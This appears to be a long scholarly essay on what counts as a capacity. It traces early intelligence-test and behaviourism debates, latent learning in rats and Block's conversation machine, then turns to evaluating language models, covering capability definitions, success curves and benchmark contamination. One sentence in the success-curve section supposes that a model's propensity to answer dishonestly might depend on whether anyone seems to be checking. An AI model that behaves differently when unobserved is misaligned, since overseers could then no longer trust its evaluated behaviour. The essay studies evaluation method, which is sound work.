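In *Postscript*, McDougall (1929) objected that Watson had looked at newborn babies, found only a few reactions and denied that human beings had any other inborn tendencies. McDougall replied that organs and functions mature after birth. Nobody would conclude from a baby's smooth chin that men learn to grow beards. This was a little unfair to Watson, who had said in the debate that some unlearned responses, such as blinking, appear only later. But McDougall's general point stands, and it applies to capacities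 as well as to the social tendencies that interested him. A child may have to learn everything she shows in a test, but how fast she learns it may depend partly on how her brain has matured.

### "Intelligence" as a rating

Bernard also had an objection unrelated to heredity. He described intelligence as a term for how effectively people adjust to their surroundings, and he listed a plumber, a scholar, an organist, a legislator and a scientist who might all be intelligent in different ways. To call them intelligent is to rate what they do. Whether persistence counts towards intelligence, for example, depends on how things turn out. We call a child unintelligent if she gives up on every problem, but we also say that a stubborn man isn't intelligent enough to know when to stop.

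If Bernard is right, a tester who cites intelligence as the cause of a good score explains no more than someone who says that a tool pulled the cork because it is a corkscrew. This objection would hold even if every difference between people were inherited.

In *A Tentative Analysis of the Primary Data of Psychology* (1921), Kantor suggests that psychologists might instead describe behaviour as patterns of response to stimuli, such as picking up a book or jumping out of the way of a missile. Most patterns consist of some preparatory responses and a final one. When there are many preparatory responses, they usually involve telling things apart, and the whole act looks intelligent. Language is especially useful because it lets people go through an action in words and work out its results before acting. On this account, a girl who multiplies 347 by 286 on paper behaves intelligently because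 of the steps that lead to her answer, and there is no need to suppose that a separate intelligence produces them.

Kantor still thought that people carry something from one occasion to the next. He explained why a tennis player plays "true to form" by the responses she has acquired and retained, and he thought that someone who knew about them could predict her play. In *The Nervous System, Psychological Fact or Fiction?* (1922), he says that people acquire capacities in this way, as specific responses to particular things. Such a capacity lasts and supports predictions, but it is much narrower than the inborn intelligence that Yerkes and Yoakum claimed to have measured.

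Bernard too held that "all intelligence is special", meaning that it depends on a person's experience and interests. He repeated a biologist's account of a boy who could multiply any three figures by any three others almost as fast as somebody wrote them down, despite severe impairments in other ways. Bernard suggested that an accidental early interest in counting might explain such feats, and noted that accountants used to train themselves to similar speed. Yet he accepted that abilities usually go together, and he wanted testers to combine many special tests into an index of a person's "general" capacity. He objected to testers who treated a single general test as if it already supplied such an index.

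### Kantor's case against the nervous system

A tester could answer Bernard by looking for a cause in the brain, as Rudolf Pintner did when he attributed intelligence to the modifiability of the nervous system. Kantor argued that this answer fails because nerves are part of every response, so explaining a response by the nerves treats part of it as its cause.

This can't be right as a general rule, because a clock's mainspring is part of the clock and explains why the hands move. Kantor had a better case against the particular explanations psychologists were offering. The philosopher and psychologist Edwin Holt, for example, had tried to explain how a child learns to keep her finger out of a candle flame. Holt supposed that she starts with one reflex for reaching and another for drawing back, and that the pain wears down the nerve path for drawing back until it is the easier of the two. He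 compared the path to a track across a snowy field, where the first five walkers do more to wear it down than the next twenty-five. Kantor objected that the "wearing down" was entirely hypothetical, and that if the child already had both reflexes, both paths must already be open.

Holt could not inspect the nerve path, and he inferred its condition from the learning it was supposed to explain. His account has the same weakness as saying that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power, although he appealed to a nerve instead of a power. Kantor proposed instead that the child acquires a new response to the candle, which has become something that hurts. That is a fair description of what she has learned, but it does not explain how she learned it either.

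### The quarrel over instincts

Psychologists were having a similar argument about instincts. McDougall had explained much of social life by inherited instincts such as pugnacity, and other writers drew up their own lists. In *Are Instincts Data or Hypotheses?* (1921), the sociologist Ellsworth Faris remarked that the lists agreed very little.

Knight Dunlap, a colleague of Watson's at Johns Hopkins, had started the controversy two years earlier. In *Are There Any Instincts?* (1919), Dunlap was willing to call unlearned responses instinctive but thought the idea of "an instinct" was confused. Herrnstein's (1972) history of the dispute, *Nature as Nurture*, recounts Dunlap's example of a lion that chases a deer and later chases a lioness. Psychologists would attribute the first chase to a predatory instinct and the second to an amatory one, even if the lion made exactly the same movements.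 Dunlap concluded that the difference lay in how the observer classified the chases.

Other critics came closer to the question of mental capacities. The philosopher G. C. Field compared the psychology of instincts to the old faculty psychology, which held that the mind has a separate power for each kind of thing it does. He argued that an instinct for gregariousness no more explains why cattle herd together than a faculty for mathematics explains how someone solves an equation. Clarence Ayres's *Instinct and Capacity I* (1921) blames the theory of instincts on an "instinct of belief-in-instincts". Ayres complained that if we know the purpose of behaviour only from the behaviour, we are saying that people behave because they behave.

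Kuo, by contrast, denied that animals inherit even a sexual interest in their own species. He cited passenger pigeons that had grown up among ring-doves and later tried to mate with them. This is evidence about where a tendency comes from, but it does not show that talk of tendencies is empty, since Kuo needed to talk about the pigeons' acquired tendency to make his point.

Herrnstein separates these two objections, which contemporaries often confused because both targeted McDougall. (Herrnstein had a stake in the subject, as he had argued the year before that differences in IQ are largely inherited.) If researchers had proved in 1925 that upbringing accounts for every difference in test scores, the result would have delighted Watson and Kuo and vindicated the complaints about Alpha. Field's objection would still have stood, because "She solved the equation because of her acquired mathematical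 ability" explains no more than the same sentence with "inborn" in place of "acquired".

Psychologists seem to have taken the objection to heredity more seriously than the objection to empty explanations. The neuropsychologist Karl Lashley complained in 1938 that heredity had become the scapegoat, while psychologists still used drives, needs and tensions to explain behaviour in the same way as the instincts they had rejected. Herrnstein's count of index entries in *Psychological Abstracts* fits this complaint. Of the entries under "instinct", "drive", "motivation" and "reinforcement", 68 per cent were under "instinct" in 1927–30 and 8 per cent in 1955–58, while the total grew from 113 to more than 460.

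Dunlap objected to treating a convenient label for a group of responses as a single thing that produces them, but he did not want to abolish the idea of capacities. According to the newspaper report *Is Instinct Just a Habit?* (1922), he meant that an animal has a "tendency" only in the sense that a bell tends to ring when someone presses the button. He did not object to using "intelligence" for the capacity to acquire or change such tendencies.

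### McDougall's pin

McDougall thought that behaviourists left out something essential even when they described behaviour correctly. In *Fundamentals of Psychology*, his side of the debate, McDougall (1929) asks the reader to imagine Watson sticking a pin into McDougall's finger. The hand jerks back. Watson repeats the experiment on a thousand hands, belonging to babies, men and monkeys, and forms a general rule. He then tries McDougall again, but this time the hand stays still and McDougall smiles at him. McDougall said that Watson could make no use of this new fact, although he might learn a good deal by asking what McDougall had felt and intended.

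Watson could have replied that he counted speech as behaviour, and that the cause of the smile might lie in McDougall's past training or in their public argument. McDougall's answer was that a strict behaviourist could record the sounds of a report but could not ask whether it was true. The example shows that a prediction of what the hand will do must take account of the person's state as well as the pin, but not that this state has to be a conscious purpose, as McDougall wanted.

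McDougall's evidence from brain injuries is more relevant to mental tests, though he did not apply it to them. Watson held that thinking is largely silent talking, but McDougall cited patients who could no longer speak coherently or understand speech or writing, yet could still play chess. These cases do not refute Watson outright, because he had allowed for some thinking without words. But such a patient would fail almost every question on the Army's Alpha test, and it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the patient could not think ahead.

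### What the testers could defend

In articles published in *The New Republic* in the autumn of 1922, Lippmann ridiculed the claim that the average American adult had the mind of a fourteen-year-old, since the average adult cannot have less than average adult intelligence. He also argued that because nobody had defined intelligence, testers had to guess which puzzles required it. They tried the puzzles on children and kept those whose results sorted the children by age and matched other people's opinions of them. Lippmann thought the results might still help a school group its pupils, provided nobody mistook them for measurements of a fixed inborn quantity.

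The charge of guessing applies to any claim about a capacity, whether inherited or learned. A test's ability to sort children by age is weak evidence that the guess was right, because shoe size would sort them too. McCullough (1922), in *Can Intelligence Be Measured?*, reported that some psychologists openly declined to define the quality being tested and called it intelligence only "for want of a better name". Witmer wrote that no one had devised a test that measured only intelligence. He considered the IQ an index of proficiency, and thought that a low one might indicate almost anything except the child's intelligence.

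Thorndike offered a way to check the guess. He wrote that testers should limit their claims to the "actual demonstrated power of prophecy" of their scores. He admitted that some testers, apparently including himself, had claimed to infer inborn capacity with a confidence that "would be very hard to justify". He still thought the tests useful. A boy who scored at the fifth percentile, with about 95 per cent of boys doing better, would rarely rise above average in any large area of mental work unless he had a great interest in it and gave it a great deal of time. Somebody could check this claim by following such boys for ten years. A behaviourist would have had little reason to object to it, since it concerns only what people do in one situation and what they do later in another.

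Boring is remembered for the slogan "Intelligence is what the tests test", an early example of what scientists later called an operational definition, which defines a quantity by how it is measured. He meant it as a starting point, though it looks like the shortcut that Terman had warned against. He regretted that psychologists had not picked a more technical word, and proposed keeping to the narrow meaning until further observation allowed them to extend it.

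The observations were correlations. If people's scores on an intelligence test partly agree with their results in selling insurance, for example, we learn something about both selling insurance and the test. Boring suggested that a correlation of 60 per cent means that an ability consists of about 60 per cent intelligence and 40 per cent something else. His figure for intelligence is too high, because the share of the variation that one measure accounts for is the square of the correlation, which here is 36 per cent. The method is still reasonable, and it makes the slogan less empty than it sounds. People's rankings could have changed every time they took a test, or been completely different on another test, but Boring reported that neither happened.

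His definition does not specify which tests are intelligence tests. He required new tests to correlate with the old ones, so he would not accept an animal's success in a maze as a sign of intelligence until someone had shown that correlation. But the old tests had no earlier tests to correlate with, so Lippmann's complaint about guessing still applies to them.

Boring also believed more than his slogan implied. He thought that the tests shared a "common factor", which he compared to power in physics, the amount of work that can be done in a given time. He compared a special ability to a machine that uses this power for a particular purpose. Some competent army surgeons had got low scores, and Boring explained that they must have acquired their skill relatively late, like cars that climb a hill in low gear. He gave no evidence that they had, so the explanation only protects his theory from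 a result that didn't fit it.

The comparison with power also combines two ideas. Boring defined power as how fast a machine does work, which is what an engine's horsepower measures and what we would explain by its cylinders and fuel. But when he added that no machine can run without power, he was thinking of something more like the current that a lathe draws from the mains. The tests, most of which had time limits, could measure how quickly people did certain kinds of mental work, but they could not directly show that each person has a single supply on which all this work depends.

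## Is a capacity anything more than a disposition to behave?

Boring compared intelligence to the power of an engine, as if a capacity were something inside a person that drives what they do. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle rejected this kind of explanation in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued that a person who acts intelligently is doing one thing in a particular way, and that no hidden mental event beforehand makes the action intelligent.

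### Ryle on skill

A clown trips and tumbles much as a clumsy man does, but on purpose and after a lot of rehearsal. Ryle argued that the skill the audience admires is a disposition, like the brittleness of glass, rather than a second performance inside the clown's head that controls the one in the ring. A camera cannot film the skill separately because a disposition is not an event. To call a glass brittle is to say that it would shatter if something hit it hard enough, and this can be true of a glass that never breaks.

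People already know how to check for such dispositions. When a soldier hits the bull's eye, we find out whether he was lucky by watching how he shoots when the wind picks up or the target moves. We might also notice that he steadies his breathing before he fires and gives his neighbour sensible advice about the range. No single sign is conclusive, but Ryle thought that a modest number of them usually establishes the skill beyond reasonable doubt. Marksmanship shows in many different acts, unlike a smoking habit, which shows in much the same act every time.

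Ryle's arithmetic example resembles the case of the two multiplication systems. Two boys give the same correct answer to a problem, one by rote while thinking about cricket and the other while thinking about what he is doing. Only the second boy has worked the problem out, and for Ryle the difference lies in how he does it and what else he can do. But Ryle thought intelligence required more than right answers to new problems. A good clock keeps time and a well-drilled circus seal never fumbles its tricks, but we call neither intelligent, because they meet a standard without applying it. An intelligent performer notices lapses, corrects them and does better next time. The calculating system always repeats one procedure, so Ryle would presumably have classed it with the clock, however many new problems it solved.

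His main argument against hidden mental causes is that they lead to a regress. Many philosophers had supposed that an action is intelligent because the agent first considers a suitable rule and then follows it. But people can choose rules stupidly. A man about to rescue a swimmer, for example, has to think of a relevant maxim and not a recipe. If he had to consider how to choose before he could choose well, and had to consider how to do that first, and so on, he could never begin.

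This regress arises only for causes that themselves need intelligence. A circuit that carries the tens in a multiplication does not have to pick a relevant maxim, so it can help explain a right answer without starting a regress. Ryle accepted that a glass broke when a stone hit it because it was brittle, but a chemist can still ask what makes it brittle. In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), the philosopher David Armstrong argued that there must be an answer, because something about the glass's present state must make it true that it would break if struck. Ryle had denied that having a disposition means being in a particular state, so their disagreement on this point is not just verbal.

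### Rats that learned without showing it

Experiments on rats had already suggested that learning can leave such a state behind. Early behaviourists mostly equated learning with a change in behaviour. In 1929 the psychologist Hugh Blodgett sent hungry rats through a six-unit maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day, another first found it on the third day, and a third found it only from the seventh day on, having eaten later in their cages until then. In the two groups that started without food in the maze, errors hardly fell until the rats found it, then dropped steeply soon afterwards.

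Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran a larger version in 1930, using a fourteen-unit maze and three groups of rats. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and one found it only from the eleventh day. All three groups began with roughly ten errors per run. After ten days, the rats that always found food made three or four errors, while the others still made around seven. The third group first found food at the end of its eleventh run, so the food could not affect its errors until the twelfth. On that run, the rats made about three errors, the same level as those that had always found food.

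Tolman called this latent learning, and held that reward affects performance rather than learning. Ormrod (2008) concludes that the delayed group must have learned just as much in the first ten days as the regularly fed rats. Some of the learning did show, because even the rats that never found food improved a little. Critics suggested that getting out of the maze was itself a small reward. That might explain how the rats learned, but they had still learned more than their behavior showed.

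This result is a problem for anyone who equates learning with a change in actual behaviour, but not for Ryle. By the tenth day, the delayed group were already disposed to run with few errors once they had found food in the maze, unlike rats that had never seen the maze. The delayed group's dispositions had therefore changed although their runs had not, just as a glass can become brittle without breaking.

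A richer disposition can therefore account for the result, but it leaves open what lasted overnight in the rats. Suppose one rat has spent ten days in this maze and another has spent ten days in a different maze of the same difficulty, and they make the same number of errors on the tenth day. If we then gave both rats food at the end of this maze, the first rat would do much better there the next day. The food was the same for both, so the difference must have been in the rats.

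Tolman proposed in 1948 that rats acquire a "cognitive map" of the maze. His opponents thought that training strengthened connections between stimuli and responses, and they often compared the brain to a telephone switchboard. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, both sides agreed that rats in such experiments got faster and made fewer errors, but they disagreed about the cause. Positing a map does more than redescribe this improvement, because it predicts what a rat will do when the usual route is closed.

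In 1946, Tolman and two colleagues tested whether rats learn where food is or only the turns that lead to it. They trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked that path and opened new paths leading in different directions. The most popular choice, which about a third of the rats made, led almost straight to where the food had been. We would not expect this preference if the rats had learned only a series of turns. But a lamp stood near the food, and the rats may have headed for the light.

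It is also unclear whether Tolman meant "map" as a convenient name for how rats behave in mazes or as something in their heads. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, disputes the usual story that the 1948 article broke with behaviourism and launched a new psychology of inner representations. *Ambivalent Tolman* describes his early project as repairing problems within behaviourism, but adds that his ambiguous wording helped later psychologists claim him as their own.

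### A name for the facts, or something more?

Psychologists could also describe the rats without mentioning maps. Clark Hull, Tolman's main rival, eventually predicted a rat's performance by multiplying its habit by its incentive. In a simplified version, suppose that ten days in the maze raise habit from 0 to 80 while incentive stays at 0.1. Performance then rises only from 0 to 8. When food appears and incentive rises to 1, performance jumps to 80 overnight. The equation fits latent learning well enough, but it leaves open whether "habit" refers to anything in the rat.

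MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, pointed out that psychologists were using theoretical terms in two ways. An intervening variable, such as electrical resistance, only summarises a relation between observable things. If 12 volts drive 2 amperes through a wire, its resistance is 6 ohms, which is just a statement of how current depends on voltage. A hypothetical construct, such as the electron, is a further entity that is supposed to exist. Physicists believe in electrons because of what they observe, but a statement about electrons means more than a list of those observations.

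Hull's earlier formula for habit strength shows how little a theorist claims by introducing an intervening variable. He multiplied four factors, which depended on the size of the reward, its delay, the timing of the signal and the number of rewarded trials. The last factor was 1 − e^(−iN), where N is the number of trials and i is a constant. If i is 0.1, the factor reaches 0.63 after ten trials and 0.86 after twenty. MacCorquodale and Meehl suggested that someone might call this factor "cumulative reinforcement". It would exist only in the sense that the equation fits the data. There are fifteen ways to group the four factors and name each group, and the choice between them is a matter of convenience because they all give the same predictions.

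If Hull adds that habit strength is a change in the nerves, the theory gains what the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called "surplus meaning". It could then be false even if the equation fits perfectly. Similarly, in physics, the hypothesis that a gas consists of tiny moving particles implies that its pressure times its volume stays constant at a fixed temperature, but the particles can't be deduced from that law.

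MacCorquodale and Meehl thought psychology would lose a good deal without hypothetical constructs. They objected to introducing a term as a summary and then using it as a construct without saying so. For example, "libido" in Freud might first be a name for a set of sexual needs, and later be described as something that flows, builds up behind a dam and turns into anxiety, although the nervous system contains no pipes that could carry it. They wanted such constructs to be at least compatible with what neighbouring sciences knew about the brain.

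The same mistake is easy to make with test scores. Suppose an evaluator defines a model's "mathematical ability" as its average score on four tests, and the scores are 80, 70, 90 and 60. The model's mathematical ability is then 75 by definition. If the evaluator then says that the model got the answers right because of its mathematical ability, that is a new claim, and it could be false even if all four scores are correct.

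Even a summary of behavior can include something that had to be discovered, however. An electric current deposits silver and also deflects a needle, and physicists had to find out that the two effects give the same measurement of the current. Similarly, people who shoot steadily, like Ryle's marksman, usually also give good advice about the wind, but we might build a machine that shoots perfectly and gives terrible advice. So when we attribute a single disposition with many different manifestations, we assume that those manifestations occur together. When they do, the obvious explanation is a common cause.

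### Block's conversation machine

If a capacity is only a disposition to behave, then two systems with the same disposition have the same capacity. The best-known counterexample is the conversation machine in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which argues against the idea that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says in a conversation. Block imagined programmers storing every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour in a machine. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. The machine would converse sensibly for an hour on any subject, but Block thought that all the intelligence it displayed belonged to the programmers.

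Nobody could build such a machine. If the judge chooses among only 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, and an hour leaves time for 30 of them, the machine needs replies for 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, different sequences. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A multiplication table also grows too large to store as the numbers get longer. A table of every product of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries, which a phone can easily store, but one for two forty-digit numbers would need about 8 × 10⁷⁹.

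Block was testing a definition, so he did not think the size mattered. If intelligence is a disposition to converse sensibly, anything with that disposition would be intelligent, including a machine too big to exist. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated that a memorising machine which obeyed the laws of physics could sustain only a conversation too short to be a serious test. Success in a longer conversation would therefore be excellent evidence of something other than look-up.

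Block and Shieber can both be right. If one shares Block's intuition about his machine, it shows that sensible conversation and intelligence are different things, but conversation could still be good evidence of intelligence in machines that anyone could build. Shieber's argument is little help with a fixed benchmark, though. The table for a conversation grows so fast because the judge can say almost anything, whereas a table for a thousand published questions needs only a thousand entries.

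Behaviour alone can expose Block's machine only if the conversation runs longer than the machine's table covers. If it has stored one hour of conversation, the judge can keep talking into the second hour, but its builders could respond by storing two. A long enough conversation would exhaust any particular table, yet a large enough table could cover any conversation of limited length. If the table covered eighty years, the judge would die before exhausting it, and nothing that anyone said to the machine would give it away. An engineer could still find out by adding blank memory to the machine. As with Miller and Chomsky's two devices, this would help a system that works out its replies but not one that looks them up in a table.

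Sceptics about language models usually make a more modest claim. Millière and Buckner describe the view that models interpolate, meaning they do well on tasks similar to their training examples and fail on tasks further away. This claim concerns how far a disposition extends. Behaviour can settle it, unlike Block's case, provided researchers can agree on what counts as similar and find out what was in the training data.

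### What a model can do if it "tries"

A model can also fail at something it is able to do, for example because it refuses the request or misreads it. Similarly, a good dancer who stays in her chair is still able to dance. A traditional philosophical account of such cases is that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this idea to AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*. On their account, a model has a capability if there are some background conditions, such as a suitable prompt, under which it reliably succeeds when it tries.

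A model is trying to add, in their sense, if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding. This doesn't require the model to want anything. They propose testing whether the output changes when somebody changes the numbers and stays the same when somebody only rewords the question. An output can pass this test and still be wrong, so a model can try to add and fail.

Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 in response to any question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct. But it still outputs 57 if the user changes 23 to 24, so it was not trying to add. Harding and Sharadin's account rightly does not count this success as evidence that the model can add.

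The account also makes sense of safety training. Developers often train a model on people's preferences so that it stops producing hate speech, but an unusual prompt can sometimes still elicit it. Harding and Sharadin think this training mostly leaves the capability intact and makes the model less likely to try. Asking a model to reason step by step, by contrast, makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

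Perfect safety training raises a difficulty for Harding and Sharadin's account. Suppose that no prompt could get the model to try to produce hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, in which case it has the capability on their account. Yet we would probably want to say that the training had removed it. Harding and Sharadin could add a requirement that the model has some available action by which it would produce hate speech, and they suggest measuring availability by how probable the action is. The model would then lack the capability, as expected, but having a capability would depend partly on what the model is likely to do. The word "try" was meant to keep capability separate from that likelihood.

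The recalling system raises a different difficulty. Suppose it leaves blank any question it has not stored. It passes both parts of the test on 347 × 286, which it has stored. Its output changes from 99,242 to a blank when a digit is changed, but stays the same when the question is reworded. On an unfamiliar problem its output is blank whatever the digits, so by this test it is not trying. Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards such outputs, leaving 90 successes in 90 attempts.

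Harding and Sharadin have two replies to this. First, they warn against crediting a model with an ability if it tries only on a narrow range of questions, and 90 problems out of 810,000 is very narrow. Second, they treat the test as a guide to the best explanation rather than a substitute for it, and looking up answers explains this system's record better than multiplying does. The second reply seems right, but it appeals to how the system produces its answers, so the account no longer rests on the behavioural test alone. They expect this in some cases, and accept that researchers may have to look inside a model.

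### Success as a curve

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that a capability is a disposition, and that a single score therefore cannot measure it. In their example, an experimenter with no theory of heat dips eight things into a cup of tea, including marked tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and people's hands. Five of them respond (a liquid passes its mark, for example, or a person flinches), so the experimenter records the tea's temperature as 62.5 per cent. This number would tend to rise with the heat of the tea, but it would also change with the choice of objects. The researchers think a score of 62.5 per cent on a collection of mathematics problems has much the same flaw.

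They propose to measure how the chance of success changes as a task gets harder, and write this as:

p(v | π, θ)

- v is the behaviour of interest, such as giving the right answer.
- π is the set of features of the situation that affect success, such as the number of digits.
- θ stands for whatever properties of the system affect it.
- p is the probability of the behaviour, given that situation and that system.

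An evaluator keeps the system fixed, varies π and records how often the system succeeds. Voudouris and colleagues insist on choosing the features and measuring them before the test. If "hard" only meant "often failed", it would be circular to explain failures by the difficulty of the problems. They find the same fault in some statistical models of test scores. They use the same formula for propensities, which depend on incentives rather than difficulty. For instance, a model's propensity to give dishonest answers might depend on whether anyone seems to be checking.

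The table below uses the formula to give the expected percentage of right answers to random multiplication problems in which both numbers have the same number of digits. Assume the calculating system runs out of working space above five digits. The slipping calculator has plenty of space but gets 1 per cent of its single-digit products wrong. Two n-digit numbers require n² such products, so its chance of a right answer is 0.99^(n²).

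| Digits in each number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating system | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with extra working space | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recalling system (90 stored answers) | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Table of all three-digit products | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slipping calculator | 99 | 96 | 91 | 85 | 78 | 70 | 61 |

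The calculating and recalling systems both scored 90 on the published test, but their curves are very different. The shape of a curve also hints at why a system fails. A sudden drop suggests that the system has run out of some resource, while a steady decline suggests that small errors are adding up.

For the recalling system, the number of digits is the wrong feature to vary, because its performance depends on whether it has stored the question. An evaluator who missed this would draw a misleading curve. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good theory of which features make problems hard for language models, and they regard finding one as the central task.

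Unlike Ryle, they require a disposition to have a causal basis. But an evaluator does not need to know what that basis is, just as one can find out how hard a knock will break a glass without knowing any chemistry. Stored answers also count as a causal basis, so on their view a complete table of three-digit products has the capability to multiply three-digit numbers. Anyone who agrees with Block will want to add a condition about the type of cause.

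Voudouris and colleagues also hope to extend the curves to tasks that nobody can safely test, much as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. This works well for the slipping calculator. An evaluator could estimate its rate of slips from its results on numbers of up to five digits, then predict 61 per cent accuracy at seven digits. The method fails for the calculating system, which gets everything right up to five digits and nothing right after that, because its early results give no sign of the drop. Extending a curve therefore requires at least a guess about what goes on inside the system, even though measuring one may not.

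### Which predictions still differ?

Some of the dispute is verbal. The complete three-digit table gives the same answer to every question as a device that calculates three-digit products and can do nothing else. A shopkeeper who needs three-digit products would say that both can multiply, and somebody who thinks that multiplying means following a procedure would say that only the device can, but they would agree about every answer that either will give. Many arguments about whether a system "really" has a capacity are verbal in the same way, if Ryle's followers let a disposition cover enough conditions and their opponents accept that a capacity must show itself under some conditions.

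The two devices do differ in how a stored error affects their answers. If one entry in the table is wrong, one of the 810,000 problems gets a wrong answer. If the calculating device has 54 as the product of 7 and 8, it gets 124,304 of the problems wrong, because it errs whenever one number contains a 7 and the other contains an 8.

These predictions do not follow from the success curve, because the curve describes a system that stays the same. In the notation of Voudouris and colleagues, the predictions concern changes in θ. Ryle could say that each one describes a further disposition, to behave in a certain way after a particular fault. But only a view about how the device works would give him a reason to expect, before anyone had seen an error, that the errors would fall on problems with a 7 and an 8.

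## What else could explain a high score or a low one?

A test result is evidence for a capacity only if the result is more likely when a system has the capacity than when it doesn't. The bigger the difference, the stronger the evidence. In the simple example of the two multiplication systems, one works out its answers and the other has memorised ninety of the published problems.

Suppose we have one of these two systems and think it is equally likely to be either. We pick one of the 100 published problems at random and the system gets it right. Both systems get 90 per cent of these problems right, so it is still equally likely to be either.

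Next we write some new problems. The calculating system still gets 90 per cent right. The recalling system should get almost none right, but suppose one in ten of the problems is in its store by mistake, so it gets 10 per cent right. A right answer is nine times as likely from the calculating system, so one right answer moves the odds that we have that system from even to nine to one, a probability of 90 per cent. A second right answer multiplies the odds by nine again, to 81 to one, or about 99 per cent.

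We chose the new problems carelessly, which weakened our evidence. If we had drawn them at random, with the same mix of three-digit and six-digit numbers as the published test, the recalling system would have got about one in 10,000 right. A single right answer would then have raised the odds to 9,000 to one.

The figure of 99 per cent also assumes that there are only two possible systems. A third, a table of all three-digit products, would get 90 per cent of the fresh problems right, just as the calculating system would. If we had thought all three systems equally likely at the start, two right answers would leave the table and the calculating system at just under 50 per cent each. Any number of further right answers on problems of this kind would not favour one over the other.

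With people we can usually ignore such possibilities, because nobody memorises 810,000 products. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* argues that this kind of background knowledge makes behaviour more informative about people than about language models. Psychologists know a lot about the methods people are likely to use and how attention, motivation and memory affect their results. Researchers know much less about the methods language models learn or how the layout of a question affects them.

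### Contamination

One rival explanation of a high score is contamination, which means that the model's training data included test items or close copies of them. This happens easily because most benchmarks are public and language models learn from much of the public internet. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), contamination grew sharply worse within about a month in the autumn of 2026 and now affects even base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions.

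One check is to write new items that match the old ones and see whether scores fall. GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,000 new problems that researchers commissioned and matched to the old ones on how many people could solve them, how many steps they took and how large the answers were. The largest drop was for a small model called Yi-6B-Chat, which got 43.7 per cent of the old problems right and 35.7 per cent of the new ones.

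*Excess Separability* (2026) notes that the leading families of models showed little or no gap. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own problems tended to have larger gaps, as we would expect if those models had memorised some of the problems. But the gaps might also have arisen because the new problems were harder in a way the matching missed, or because the models had learned GSM8K's style.

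The gap shows how much recall raised a score, which can be much less than the amount a model had memorised. For example, math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl got 82.6 per cent on the old problems and 75.4 per cent on the new ones. If recall explains the whole difference, and the model could solve 75.4 per cent of the old problems without it, then it had memorised about 29 per cent of them. Most of that memorising made no difference to the score, because the model would have solved about three-quarters of those problems anyway. By the same reasoning, a model that gets 96 per cent on the old problems and 95 per cent on the new ones could have memorised a fifth of the test. A small gap is therefore poor evidence that a model had never seen the test, though it is good evidence that the model would have scored nearly as well without seeing it.

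For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. They tested 25 models, found that accuracy consistently fell, and concluded that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning. They also added clauses that looked relevant but weren't. One problem asked how many kiwis Oliver had picked over three days and mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. Golsefid (2026) notes in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* that a single such clause could cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent.

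The evidence from changing names and numbers is weaker than it first looked. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and accounted for the similarity between the 50 versions of each problem. The change in accuracy was statistically significant for only eight models. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. They found no explanation except patterns learned in training for just two models. This undermines the general conclusion about reasoning, but the other models may still have been affected, since a test built on 100 problems can easily miss a small drop.

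These studies used models that are now old, and the retest left out the leading commercial ones. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students. They disguised the problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the words, writing the text in a zigzag across a grid or weaving two problems together, and told the models how to undo each disguise. GPT-5.4 lost 3 per cent of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 per cent. Some open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lost around half.

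However, the disguised problems came from the 2024 and 2025 contests, which were already public, and their answers were unchanged. A model that undid the disguise could still have recalled the answer. So the experiment shows that the best models can handle problems presented in a strange way, but it doesn't rule out contamination, which changing the numbers would do.

*MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real people and things in a document with invented ones so that memory could no longer help. It then asked models questions that required reasoning about the document. All nine models did worse when the replacement also changed the right answer. When the answer stayed the same, the change in scores ranged from a fall of 6.0 points to a rise of 1.5. This suggests that the models had answered some of the original questions partly from memory, although the document contained the information they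 needed.

### Shortcuts and narrow training

A system can also get new items right without the capacity the test is meant to measure. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test with a section on logical fallacies. A model can answer many of its questions by recalling a definition, so a high score there does not show that the model can find the flaw in an unfamiliar argument.

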